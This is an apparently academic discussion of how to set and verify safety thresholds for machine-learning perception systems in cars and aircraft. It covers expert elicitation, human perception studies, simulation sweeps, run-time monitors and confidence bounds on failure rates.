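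A regulator could use such a table to set a capability threshold, for example by requiring that the probability stay below 50%. Based on Group A's answers, the threshold would fall somewhere between the two-hour and four-hour exercises, while Group B's answers never reach 50%. The average of all five experts crosses 50% between the last two exercises, at a point that neither group's answers support. The average on the hardest exercise, 58%, is also far from every individual expert's estimate. A larger panel would narrow the confidence interval but would not settle whether exercises predict real attacks. That would require an experiment on people working with and without AI.

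A larger study followed in December 2025. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The experts estimated ten risk factors in a model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, each at five levels of AI ability, so each person made up to 50 estimates in each of two rounds. For every estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in between.

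The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and they disagreed more about quantities when the model was assumed to be more capable. One expert estimated that a factor would be a third as large with AI as without it, apparently overlooking the baseline. The analysts checked whether experts whose answers were far from the group's average also gave wider ranges. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. This check isn't calibration in Cooke's sense, because the whole group could be wrong. The analysts gave all the experts equal weight.

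The same study tried panels of simulated experts, produced by a language model with five different role descriptions. Their probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower, and their estimate of the total increase in risk could be less than a tenth of the human experts'. The study advises against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage. This is a serious limit for setting a threshold, since a tenfold difference in estimated risk could easily move a system across a harm limit.

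### Experts who have had no feedback

People become well calibrated by making many predictions and learning the results. Weather forecasters see every day whether they were right, but experts get little such feedback on machine-learning models, which have short service records. An expert's good score on older questions may therefore be weak evidence of how well they can judge a new system.

One reply to this objection is that developers can choose calibration questions very close to the target, for example by withholding an existing model's test results and asking experts to predict them. Lorenz and Fritz do this with panels of language models. They hide one AI agent's success rate on a security benchmark and have the panel estimate it from the other agents' results. The panels based on two leading models were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 when using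 the other agents' mean as the estimate. Human experts could take the same test and would get the feedback they are said to lack.

The results also show that this reply has limits. On one of the three benchmarks, the largest errors came when the hidden agent outperformed every agent the panel had seen, as a new system often does. The panelists' ranges of plausible values contained the true value only 39–80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Discussion reduced the differences between role descriptions from 2.4 points to 0.5 but hardly changed the differences between the underlying language models (4.8 to 4.4). Agreement among five simulated experts may therefore provide little more evidence than one expert's opinion.

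The developer can also divide the question into parts. Long records already exist for stopping distances and the speeds at which pedestrians are hit, so experts need to judge only the new parts, such as how often misses cluster at dusk. Murray and colleagues point out that dividing the question too finely introduces errors, because experts may imagine different events for each part, and the combined estimates may then not describe any real situation.

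The objection seems right for large leaps in technology but too strong for a successor that resembles systems already tested. For a large leap, the developer should treat the elicited threshold as provisional and score the experts again once the first results arrive.

### What the safety case should record

Reviewers cannot check a threshold if the safety case justifies it only with "experts agreed on 2.0%". The safety case should name the panel members, with their qualifications and interests, and include the exact question, every individual estimate before and after discussion, the reasons, and the method used to combine the estimates. Naming experts may make them less candid, so Murray and colleagues, in their pilot, listed the participants who consented but labelled the estimates and reasons with numbers instead of names. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019),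 which used Cooke's model, also kept individual judgements and weights anonymous.

The reasons experts give can reveal mistakes that are not apparent from their estimates alone. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study with simulated experts, the estimates of ransom payments were too low. The briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. In each panel, four of the five experts had multiplied these to get $165,000 and started from that figure, although the question was about the amount paid when a victim does pay. Once the wording made this explicit, most of the shortfall disappeared.

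Reviewers also have to read the explanations closely. To test whether an expert reviewer would do so, Murray and colleagues falsified three of twelve probabilities and their explanations before sending them to him. He objected to all three. One reviewer is weak evidence, but other developers could easily repeat the test.

The safety case should also record dissent. In the braking example, it should report the equal-weight result of 0.58% beside the chosen 2.0%, along with Costa's reasons. His calibration score shows that he is overconfident, but his argument may still be right, and he may be the only one who thought about unlit roads.

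Bloomfield and colleagues record such doubts as defeaters, each attached to the claim it challenges. They list incomplete analysis, insufficient testing and personal bias among the sources of doubt, and suggest looking for more by building a counter-case to refute the claim. The defeaters for the claim that 2.0% keeps collisions within the limit might look like this:

| Defeater | What would settle it |
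|---|---|
| The limit is reached at a lower miss rate | Collision data from the first cars in service |
| The experts assumed daylight | Their written reasons, then trials at night |
| Ahmed and Brandt relied on the same accident study | The sources each of them cited |
| The calibration questions concerned brakes, not detection | New questions based on withheld detector results |

The first entry would be evidence against the claim itself, while the others would weaken the reasons for believing it. Without an owner and a deadline, an entry will stay unresolved while the cars are on the road. If night trials confirm Costa's concern, the developer has to reconsider the 2.0% threshold, no matter how well Ahmed and Brandt scored.

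## Can an experiment show where a threshold should lie?

Night trials could show whether Costa was right about unlit roads. An experiment can replace an expert's guess about the point at which people stop recognising a sign or a car starts to hit pedestrians. The developer still has to define beforehand what counts as a failure, and this definition can change the threshold considerably.

### What people can still recognise

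In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) start from the rule that if a change to a picture doesn't affect people's answers, it shouldn't affect the model's. To find out which changes people tolerate, they recruited about 2,000 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

Hu and colleagues used a checklist of hazards in computer vision to help choose the image changes. Of 50 image transformations in two standard collections, 45 matched a hazard on the list, and 31 of those could produce a continuous range of effects. The researchers tested eight, including frost, blur and changes in brightness.

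The settings of a transformation are a poor measure of its effect, because brightening can ruin a bright picture and improve a dark one. Hu and colleagues therefore defined a visual-change score:

v = 0 if the change is invisible or improves the picture, and v = 1 − VIF otherwise.

Visual information fidelity (VIF) is an existing measure of image quality that equals 1 when the changed picture is as good as the original. A second existing measure determines whether people can see the change.

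Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and said whether it showed a car. Nobody saw two versions of the same picture. For each transformation, there were 1,000 pairs of original and changed pictures, and five people judged each picture, giving 5,000 answers on changed pictures. Hu and colleagues sorted these answers by visual change, divided the scale into intervals and smoothed the results. They then used a one-sided binomial test to find where people began to do significantly worse than on the originals.

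They did this once for correctness (the share of right answers) and once for consistency (the share of answers that stayed the same after the change). A developer can test a model for consistency without knowing the right answers. The thresholds for ImageNet photographs were as follows.

| Change | Correctness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
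| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Colour channels | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

For frost, a model must be at least as accurate on pictures with a visual change of up to 0.84 as on the originals. With a visual change of up to 0.91, its answers must also stay as consistent as they are under the slightest changes. The paper's text gives 0.8 and 0.86 for brightness, which doesn't match its table. The contrast figures are also odd, since people kept their accuracy up to 0.77 but became inconsistent at 0.28. That could happen if lower contrast corrected about as many mistakes as it caused, or it could be chance.

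The thresholds hold only for pictures similar to those in the experiment. On the much smaller CIFAR-10 pictures, the correctness threshold was 0.61 for frost and 0.60 for JPEG compression. A car maker would have to repeat the experiment with pictures from its own camera. It should probably also give people more time to view each picture, because drivers look at a sign for longer than a fifth of a second. People would then tolerate larger changes, so the model would have to meet a stricter requirement.

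Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. Some failed badly, including RLAT, a CIFAR-10 model whose accuracy fell from 99.4% to 91.3% under changes in contrast that people tolerated. ResNet50, a widely used network, was among those that barely failed, as its accuracy fell from 99.5% to 99.1% under Gaussian noise.

Such a small loss fails because the requirement allows no loss. The model passes only if the upper confidence limit for its loss is zero or less, so a model with no loss would pass only about one test in 20. Several models failed even though their consistency was slightly better than required. The method makes the opposite assumption about people, which is that they tolerate a change until the data show otherwise.

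### A larger experiment gives a stricter threshold

A range defined by "no significant drop" depends on how many answers the experimenter collects. Suppose people are right about 95% of the original pictures. With n answers in an interval, a one-sided 5% test counts a drop as significant if it exceeds roughly

1.645 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / n).

That is about 5 percentage points for 50 answers and 0.5 points for 5,000. (The exact binomial test is coarser for small samples and requires a drop of 7 points with 50 answers.) The larger experiment can detect a smaller drop, which occurs at a smaller visual change, so it gives a lower value of v. This makes the threshold stricter for the people but more lenient for the model, which only has to withstand smaller visual changes.

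The number of intervals has the same effect. With 5,000 answers, each interval has about 50 if there are 100 intervals and about 500 if there are 10. Smoothing reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Hu and colleagues checked that two random subsets, each with 60% of the pictures, gave curves similar to those from the full data. This shows that the choice of pictures matters little, but it is a weak check on sample size because using 60% of the data raises the smallest detectable drop by only about 30%.

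The developer can repair the method by choosing, before the experiment, the largest drop in people's accuracy to tolerate, say 2 points. The tolerated range then ends at the largest visual change for which the developer can conclude, with 95% confidence, that accuracy falls by less than 2 points. Drug trials use the same approach and call the largest tolerable drop the non-inferiority margin.

To compare the two rules, suppose that people's accuracy falls by 20v⁴ points at visual change v. The drop is then 1.25 points at v = 0.5 and 20 points at v = 1. Typical results would be:

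| Answers per interval | Limit by "no significant drop" | Limit by "drop below 2 points" |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.71 | none |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| 5,000 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| 50,000 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

Under the significance rule, the limit keeps falling towards zero as the experiment grows. With a fixed tolerable drop, it approaches 0.56, the visual change at which true accuracy falls by 2 points. An experiment with 50 answers per interval can't establish any tolerated range under the fixed-drop rule, even if people do just as well as on the originals. That would take about 320 answers per interval.

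The same repair works for the model. ResNet50's estimated loss under Gaussian noise was 0.45 points with a standard deviation of 0.61, so its upper limit is 0.45 + 1.645 × 0.61, about 1.5 points. The model would pass if the developer allowed a loss of 2 points but fail if only 1 were allowed. The developer should apply the limit to each interval separately, because Hu and colleagues average the model's results over the whole range, which can hide a large loss in one interval. If a tenth of the test pictures have heavy frost and the model loses 15 points on those alone, its average loss is only 1.5 points.

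Someone has to justify the 2 points too, but a developer can relate a loss of accuracy to harm much more easily than a visual change of 0.56. In Pai's airport example, the detector may miss up to 12.4% of images. If it misses 10% in clear weather, frost may add at most 2.4 points, provided the misses are independent and nothing else uses any of the allowance.

The paper's formula also needs a correction. It ends the range at the first interval where the probability that people do worse is at least 0.05, so even weak evidence of a drop would end it. The paper's text describes a statistically significant drop, which requires strong evidence, and thresholds as high as 0.98 suggest that the text is correct.

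### Extending the method to object detection

An object detector has to locate objects and name them. *DecompoVision* (Hu, Marsso and colleagues, 2023) splits such tasks into simpler ones and uses human data to set a requirement for each. The supplementary page *Reliability Requirements* explains how to combine these requirements. If people tolerate frost up to 0.8 when locating cars and up to 0.6 when naming them, the threshold for the whole task is the smaller value, 0.6. The page also proves that a model that meets the requirement for every part meets the one for the whole task, as long as the overall score is the product of the separate scores, because the product can't fall unless one of those scores does.

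This guarantee changes once the developer allows a small drop. If both scores fall by a tolerable 2 points, from 95% to 93%, their product falls by almost 4 points, from 90.3% to 86.5%. The developer therefore has to divide the total allowed drop among the parts.

Detection also has two kinds of error, measured by precision, the share of reported objects that are really there, and recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds. Both change with the operating point, which produces a curve of possible precision-recall pairs. The method runs the binomial test for precision and for recall at points on this curve with enough data, and keeps the smaller of the two tolerated ranges. It then takes the threshold for the whole curve from the point with the most human data. The test can detect the smallest drop there, so sample size influences this threshold too.

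### Can people see a change of 8/255?

The usual reason for a small perturbation budget is that people can't see the change. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tested this with 330 people. Each participant saw ten bird photographs in five versions, the original and four attacked with budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, and had to say whether each of the 50 pictures had been altered. They almost always missed changes of 1/255, noticed changes of 4/255 more than half the time, and noticed over 80% of changes at 8/255, the usual budget for small photographs.

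In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) studied attacks on software that reads the bubbles on voting papers. They called changes of up to 8/255 imperceptible, illustrating this judgement with sample pictures, and thought that changes became noticeable on a screen at 16/255.

The bird photographs measured 224 × 224 pixels and the ballot bubbles 40 × 50, so a photograph had 25 times as many pixels in which a viewer could spot a pattern. At the study's scanning resolution of 200 dots per inch, a bubble is only about 5 by 6 millimetres on paper.

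The methods differed as well. Redgrave and Czajka showed participants examples of altered pictures beforehand, told them to look for alterations and let them see several versions of the same bird. A voter, by contrast, isn't looking for a faint pattern around an empty bubble. Mahmood and colleagues relied on their own impression, and they knew which pictures they had altered. Nobody has measured how much of the disagreement comes from the pictures and how much from the method. To separate the two, the same participants would have to judge both kinds of picture under the same instructions.

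An 80% detection rate is also hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate. Participants with that detection rate can clearly see the change if they call 10% of untouched pictures altered, but are mostly guessing "yes" if they call 60% of untouched pictures altered.

Whether the visibility of a change matters depends on whether a person checks the images. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that small changes are more dangerous because a human operator might notice large ones. That supports testing at 1/255 or 2/255 when someone checks the images. A self-driving car has no such operator, and a visible sticker that makes it misread a stop sign is just as harmful as an invisible change. People can notice changes far too small to make them misread the sign, so the car's developer needs to know when people stop reading it correctly, as in the experiment with frost.

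### How far apart are the classes?

A developer can look for a limit in labelled pictures instead of asking people. The work of Dong and colleagues suggested that half the separation between classes is a ceiling for a perturbation target, where the separation is the distance between the closest pictures with different labels. In 2020, Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues measured this separation for standard image sets and found that it was more than twice the customary perturbation budgets, so those budgets don't force a classifier to make mistakes on the pictures in these sets.

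The separation has a similar weakness to the significance test if it is used as an upper limit on a threshold. Adding pictures to a collection can reduce the smallest distance but never increase it, so a developer with more data tends to get a lower limit. A single picture that appears twice with different labels reduces the limit to zero. The closest pair also sets the limit for every other picture. If a "50" sign and a "60" sign are 0.4 apart, the limit is 0.2 even for stop signs that look nothing like the other signs.

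Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, replace the single distance with a score that depends on the picture and on the direction of the change. They call a direction unsafe if a large enough step in it changes the picture's true class. For a change δ to a picture x, the score is

d(x, δ) = the largest value of max(δ·u, 0) / g(x, u) over all unsafe directions u.

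Here u has length 1, δ·u is the distance the change covers in direction u, and g(x, u) is the distance to the class boundary in that direction. If the boundary is a straight line, a change that goes straight to its nearest point scores 1.

The earlier example with two numbers shows how this works. The picture (3, 4) was at a distance of 4 from a straight boundary. Suppose that this line now separates the true classes, and that a change has length L and makes an angle a with the shortest path to the line. The score works out as

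d = L(1 + cos a) / 8.

A change of length 4 scores 1 if it goes straight to the line, 0.5 if it runs parallel to the line and 0 if it goes directly away. Every change that crosses the line scores more than 1, but a parallel change of length 10 also scores more than 1 (1.25) and never crosses.

This gives the value 1 a justification that 8/255 lacks. If a developer requires a classifier to withstand all changes that score below 1, the classifier never has to keep an answer that has become wrong. With a threshold above 1, meeting the requirement can mean giving wrong answers. This justifies 1 only as an upper limit, so a developer who requires 0.5 would need a separate reason.

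For real pictures, nobody knows exactly where the true boundary lies. Muthukumar and colleagues therefore take the directions towards a selection of training pictures from other classes and assume, as a heuristic, that the boundary lies halfway to each. If the true boundary is only a third of the way along, a change that reaches it scores 0.67, and a requirement that covers scores up to 1 would include changes that turn one object into another. A developer could test the assumption by showing people blends of two pictures and recording the mixture at which they change their answer.

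The practical score also puts some harmless changes above 1. In one example with a lionfish, a change to another class scored 3.30, strong Gaussian noise 0.51 and JPEG compression 0.12. Heavy frost scored 2.31 and fog 1.87, although the image still showed a lionfish. A requirement that covers only scores up to 1 would therefore leave out severe frost and fog, which are among the conditions a road-sign classifier most needs to handle.

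### Degrading perception until the car fails

Unlike these experiments, a simulation sweep can show how many perception errors the rest of the car can tolerate. The simulator contains the exact position of every pedestrian, so the engineer can start with perfect perception and then delete a growing share of detections, shift their bounding boxes or delay them. After each step, the engineer runs all the scenarios again and records the collisions. The target threshold is the error rate at which collisions reach the limit on harm.

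The simulation should be closed-loop, meaning that the car's actions affect what its camera sees next. In a recording of a real drive, the car follows the same path whatever the detector does, so a late detection can't cause a late stop.

A small calculation shows what such a sweep might find. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs about 12 metres to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead, the car can travel 18 metres before it must brake. A camera taking 10 images per second then has at least 12 chances to detect the pedestrian in time. If the pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead, the camera has only two chances. Suppose that one detection triggers the brakes, that misses are independent and that at most 1% of these emergencies are allowed to end in a collision.

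| Emergencies in the sweep | Highest tolerable miss rate |
|---|---|
| All at 30 metres | 68% |
| 1 in 100 at 15 metres, the rest at 30 | 65% |
| Half at 15 metres, half at 30 | 14% |
| All at 15 metres | 10% |

The threshold varies almost sevenfold depending on which scenarios the engineer chooses. A sweep therefore needs evidence of how often each kind of emergency occurs on real roads, or a separate limit for each kind. The simulated errors also need to be realistic. If the detector always misses a pedestrian in either all the images or none, the tolerable miss rate is 1% in every row, so the engineer should vary how strongly misses cluster as well as how often they occur. If collisions rise steeply beyond some miss rate, that rate may be a suitable threshold, but if they rise gradually, the engineer has to use the limit on harm to set it.

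The closed-loop tests of SMIRK, the simulated braking system, provide only one point on such a curve. With a detector that scored 94.4%, the tests produced 2 collisions in 25 scenarios.

### When should a monitor raise the alarm?

Developers also use simulation to set thresholds for run-time monitors, which raise an alarm when a model's answers may be unreliable during use. *Keep your Distance*, by Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, does this for SafeML, a monitor that measures the statistical distance between recent inputs and the training data. If the distance exceeds a cut-off, the system can hand over to a human. This cut-off is an operating point, while the target threshold is the accuracy that the monitor should protect.

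Farhad and colleagues used CARLA, a driving simulator, to train a model that classifies driving as safe, moderate or dangerous. A power analysis, which calculates how much data a test needs to detect a difference of a given size, showed that they needed at most 91 samples. They multiplied this by 1.3 and chose 120, or four seconds of driving at 30 frames per second. A power analysis requires the developer to specify what difference matters, much like specifying a tolerable drop, but they took that difference from their training and test data, not from an estimate of harm.

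The cut-off started at the average distance between the training data and the inputs that the model had misclassified, then rose in steps of 0.1 standard deviations. For one distance measure, the average was 0.087 and the standard deviation 0.02, so each step added 0.002. The bad batches that the monitor caught and the good batches that triggered a false alarm were counted at each step. This gave usable cut-offs for three of the four distance measures with moderate driving, but the monitor separated good from bad batches much less well with dangerous driving.

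The experiment counted a batch as good if the model classified 80% of its samples correctly, and as bad if it got every sample wrong. The 80% was an assumption, and according to the paper the figure should come from the application's requirements. The experiment also provides little evidence about a batch with 50% accuracy, which could be just as dangerous on the road as a bad batch but harder for the monitor to recognise. A closed-loop sweep could replace the assumed 80% with the accuracy at which the car starts to fail.

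The batch size also affects safety. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 56 metres in the four seconds the monitor needs to fill a batch. That delay may be short enough for responding to gathering fog, but it is too long when a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead.

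## How much evidence shows that a threshold has been met?

Suppose a pedestrian detector is allowed to miss at most 10% of images, a threshold based on a simulation sweep, and it misses 90 of 1,000 test images. The measured miss rate of 9% meets the threshold, but the true rate, meaning the rate over an unlimited number of similar images, may not. A detector with a true miss rate of 10.5% would miss 90 or fewer of 1,000 images about one time in 15.

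A threshold therefore needs a decision rule, which usually names an upper or lower confidence bound. An upper 95% bound is a limit calculated from the sample using a method that places it above the true value in 95% of repeated samples. For 90 misses in 1,000 images, the observed miss rate is 9% and the upper 95% bound is about 10.6%. The developer could adopt any of three rules.

| Rule | Most misses allowed in 1,000 | Chance that a 12% detector passes | Chance that an 8% detector passes |
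|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound below 10% | 84 | under 0.1% | 70% |
| Measured rate at most 10% | 100 | 3% | 99% |
| Lower bound not above 10% | 116 | 37% | almost 100% |

The first rule requires the developer to prove that the detector is good enough, while the last accepts the detector unless someone else proves otherwise. A safety case normally needs the first rule, even though it rejects three in ten detectors with a true rate of 8%. The rule should also state which images count, because the bound doesn't apply to other kinds of images.

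### Three sample sizes

The simplest case is a test with no failures. A system with failure rate p passes n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound on p is the value that makes this probability 0.05, and it is close to 3/n. Pai's airport system must have a probability of at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of failing to confirm a sign, so the developer needs about 15,000 approaches without such a failure to show with 95% confidence that the system meets the threshold.

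A good detector could easily fail that test. If the detector has an independent 10% chance of missing each image, the system misses 5 × 10⁻⁵ of signs, which is a quarter of the limit, but it would still probably miss at least one sign in 15,000 approaches. A longer test can allow a few misses at the same confidence.

| Missed signs allowed | Approaches needed | Chance that this detector passes |
|---|---|---|
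| 0 | 15,000 | 47% |
| 1 | 23,700 | 67% |
| 2 | 31,500 | 79% |
| 3 | 38,800 | 87% |

The chance that a good system passes is the power of the test. For a threshold κ and a true rate p below it, the number of trials needed for 95% confidence and 80% power is roughly

n = [(1.645 √(κ(1 − κ)) + 0.842 √(p(1 − p))) / (κ − p)]².

Mu and Lim use a formula of this kind for robustness tests in *Get Global Guarantees* (2025). With a threshold of κ = 10%, the developer needs about 180 images if the true rate is 5%, 1,300 if it is 8%, 5,400 if it is 9% and 555,000 if it is 9.9%. Improving the detector can therefore take less work than collecting enough images to show that a barely adequate one passes.

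In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds whatever the true rate is:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Here ε is the largest error the developer accepts in the measured rate, and δ is the chance of a larger error. Pai requires a measured miss rate of at most 0.1 to show that the true rate is at most 0.124. He sets ε to 0.012, half the gap between those rates, and δ to 0.001. The test then needs 26,393 independent images, a number that is so large mostly because of three cautious choices.

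| Calculation | Accepted error | Confidence | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial, one-sided | 0.024 | 95% | 510 |
| Hoeffding | 0.024 | 95% | 3,200 |
| Hoeffding | 0.024 | 99.9% | 6,600 |
| Hoeffding | 0.012 | 99.9% | 26,400 |

Hoeffding's inequality requires a large sample here because it allows for rates near 50%, where measurements vary most. Halving the accepted error quadruples the sample, and Pai gives no reason for choosing exactly half. He also sets δ to the same order of magnitude as the safety objective, but the two don't need to be similar, because δ is the chance of a misleading test and the objective limits how often the system fails.

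All these numbers assume independent images. If each approach supplies 12 images whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, each image counts as only 1/(1 + 11 × 0.5), or about 0.15, of an independent image. The developer would then need roughly 172,000 images from 14,300 approaches rather than 2,200.

### Thresholds that a test cannot separate

If a regulator relaxes the pedestrian detector's limit from 10% to 10.5%, the number of misses the strict rule allows in 1,000 images rises from 84 to 88. But the count for a single detector varies between test sets with a standard deviation of more than 9, so a test of this size can't distinguish a detector that meets the 10% limit from one that meets only the 10.5% limit. Showing with 80% power that a detector with a true miss rate of 10% is below 10.5% would take about 23,000 images.

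Developers often allow for measurement error by testing against a stricter value than the one they need, as Pai does by using 0.1 when the requirement is 0.124. They should avoid counting the same error twice. If they require the upper confidence bound to be below 0.1, the bound already covers sampling error, and the gap between 0.1 and 0.124 allows for other problems, such as unrepresentative images. That may be sensible, but developers should explain in the safety case what the gap is for.

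### Reused test sets

A developer who tests 20 versions of a model on the same images and keeps the first to pass has 20 chances to get a pass by luck. If every version has a true miss rate of exactly 10%, each test has a 5% chance of wrongly passing it, and the results are independent, the probability that at least one version passes is 64%. Versions of one model tend to fail on the same images, so the real probability is lower, but still above 5%.

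If all the versions are fixed before the test, the developer can correct for this by dividing δ by 20 in Hoeffding's inequality, which raises the required sample only from 26,393 to about 36,800 images. The correction doesn't work if engineers study the errors and repair the model between tests, because each new version then depends on the test images. In that case, the developer needs a test set that the team hasn't seen.

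### Test data unlike the field

A confidence bound accounts only for random variation in sampling from one source of data. Suppose a detector misses 5% of pedestrians by day and 20% at night, and 90% of the test images were taken by day. The measured miss rate will be about 6.5%, with a very narrow confidence interval if there are a million images. But if half the pedestrians appear at night when the detector is in service, the true miss rate is 12.5%.

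*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) distinguishes the statistical precision of evidence from its validity, which depends on assumptions about, for example, how well the test inputs match those in service. It concludes that a safety case needs qualitative arguments about these assumptions as well as statistics.

Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements*, try to include such doubts in the calculation itself. They use subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. After r successes and s failures, belief is usually r/(r + s + 2), disbelief s/(r + s + 2) and uncertainty 2/(r + s + 2), so uncertainty shrinks as evidence accumulates.

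Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, applied the method to a classifier that recognised 470 of 480 pictures of construction signs, a recall of 98%. The lower bound of the 95% interval was 95.6%. They reduced this bound to 94% because the classifier's scores were not perfectly calibrated. They also tried different values for coverage, the share of specified combinations of conditions that appear in the data. The lower bound was about 91% at 99% coverage and about 70% at 90% coverage.

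The step from 98% to 95.6% is ordinary statistics and easy to defend, but the other steps are less convincing. Poor calibration doesn't change how many signs the classifier recognised, so it doesn't make the count of 470 out of 480 less accurate. The coverage discount can also push the recall estimate below the worst case. If all combinations were equally common and the classifier missed every sign in the untested tenth, its recall would be about 0.9 × 95.6%, or 86%, rather than 70%. Herd and Burton say further analysis must establish how well their distributions capture the real statistical uncertainty.

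The size of the discount is sometimes an explicit judgement. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) starts from a traffic-cone detector that found 2,334 cones and missed 106. The sample alone leaves an uncertainty of only 0.0008, so the method adds more by hand for doubts about data quality. A reviewer can then see and dispute this allowance, which is better than leaving the doubt out of the number.

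### Averages that hide bad conditions

A detector can meet a threshold on average but fail badly in fog. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) divide the operating conditions into situations, such as "rainy night", and keep a separate estimate for each. They tested an object detector on the validation images of BDD100K, a large driving dataset. Its results for detecting people were as follows:

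| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% |

Herd and colleagues treat the foggy case mainly as a reason to collect more data or restrict use. But if its 22 results are independent, they are already enough to show that the rate in fog is far below the average. Their 95% interval runs from about 10% to 44%, and even the upper end is well short of the average. The results may not be independent, though, since the 22 people could come from just a few pictures.

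CUBICS also combines the situations into one overall estimate. For detecting people, this estimate has 21 times as much uncertainty as the pooled one, because it accounts for scarce data in some situations and for doubt about how often each occurs. As ordinary intervals, the pooled recall is 65.3% plus or minus 0.6 points, and the combined recall is 65.3% plus or minus about 2.8 points. If the required recall were 64% at 95% confidence, the detector would pass on the pooled estimate and fail on the combined one. Across four classes of object, the combined estimate had 15 to 25 times as much uncertainty as the pooled one.

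The method can't make up for missing data. The data included only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. CUBICS gives an estimated recall of 33%, but that figure comes almost entirely from the starting assumption that success and failure are equally likely. The number of situations also grows quickly as conditions are added. Ten conditions with two values each make 1,024 situations, so at 180 images per situation the developer needs about 184,000 images. Herd and colleagues add that their method treats missing a nearby pedestrian the same as missing a distant one, and that it can't detect the effect of conditions left off the list.

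### Robustness scores and stronger attacks

If a model classifies 950 of 1,000 pictures correctly under an attack, the lower 95% confidence bound on its accuracy under that attack is a little under 94%. A stronger attack on the same pictures might leave only 800 correct. The bound accounts only for the sampling of pictures, not for how well the attack searches for errors. Mu and Lim add that attack scores may even rank models in the wrong order, since training against one attack can make a model look stronger against that attack specifically. A requirement based on attacks should therefore name the attack and its settings, and the developer should repeat the test when a better attack appears.

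A developer can avoid the search by measuring probabilistic robustness, which requires that at most a share κ of the changes within a given distance cause an error. The developer estimates this share by testing random changes. With κ = 1%, a picture needs 299 random changes without an error for 95% confidence. Mu and Lim report that an earlier method used 100 changes, which is too few to establish this limit at that confidence even if the model makes no errors.

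Decision rules are easy to get wrong, as the paper's own example shows. A model makes 2 errors in 30 random changes, and an approximate formula gives a lower bound of 1.53% for its error rate. A lower bound above 1% is evidence that the rate exceeds 1%, but the paper treats it as accepting the claim that the rate is at most 1%, and attributes this to the approximation. To accept the claim, the developer would need an upper bound below 1%.

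Mu and Lim also propose a single score, "tower robustness", the probability of a correct answer after a random change to a random picture. The developer doesn't have to choose κ, but the score is another average, so a model that always fails on 1% of pictures gets the same score as one that fails on 1% of changes to every picture. Random changes are also a poor test of resistance to a deliberate attacker.

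### Very low failure rates

In 1993, software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that testing alone can't show that software meets the very low failure rates required of the most critical systems. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 aircraft flying day and night.

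The number of miles needed depends on the crash rate used as the threshold. Waymo's combined human benchmark for crashes with serious or worse injuries is 0.21 per million miles, so about 14 million miles without such a crash would show that a fleet's rate is below it, which is a long but feasible test.

One way to reduce the testing is to build the system from two independent channels, so that harm occurs only when both fail. Each channel then needs a failure rate of only about 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which takes 95,000 hours of testing to show. But two networks trained on similar data probably don't fail independently. Showing by testing alone that they fail together no more than once in a billion hours would again take three billion hours.

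Another reply is Bayesian and uses evidence from before the test. Lee (2015), in *Uncertainty in Demonstrating Requirements*, proposes this because safety requirements are often fixed values, while the evidence for meeting them contains both random variation and gaps in knowledge. In the airport example, suppose design reviews and simulation give a reviewer some confidence that the system misses no more than 10⁻⁴ of signs. The most pessimistic assumption compatible with this is that the true rate is either exactly 10⁻⁴ or just above the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴. Each approach without a missed sign then makes the lower rate slightly more likely.

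| Confidence before the test | Approaches without a miss to reach 95% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 29,400 |
| 80% | 15,600 |
| 90% | 7,500 |

A reviewer who begins by giving the system a 50% chance of being acceptable needs more evidence than the 15,000 approaches calculated earlier. A test of that size limits how often an unacceptable system would pass, but doesn't give the probability that a passing system is acceptable.

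Prior evidence helps much less when the threshold is 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. Suppose the reviewer is 90% confident that the rate is 10⁻¹⁰ and otherwise assumes it is just above 10⁻⁹. A million hours without a failure would raise that confidence to only about 90.01%. Almost all of the final confidence comes from the prior, so the Bayesian reply doesn't answer Littlewood and Strigini's objection.

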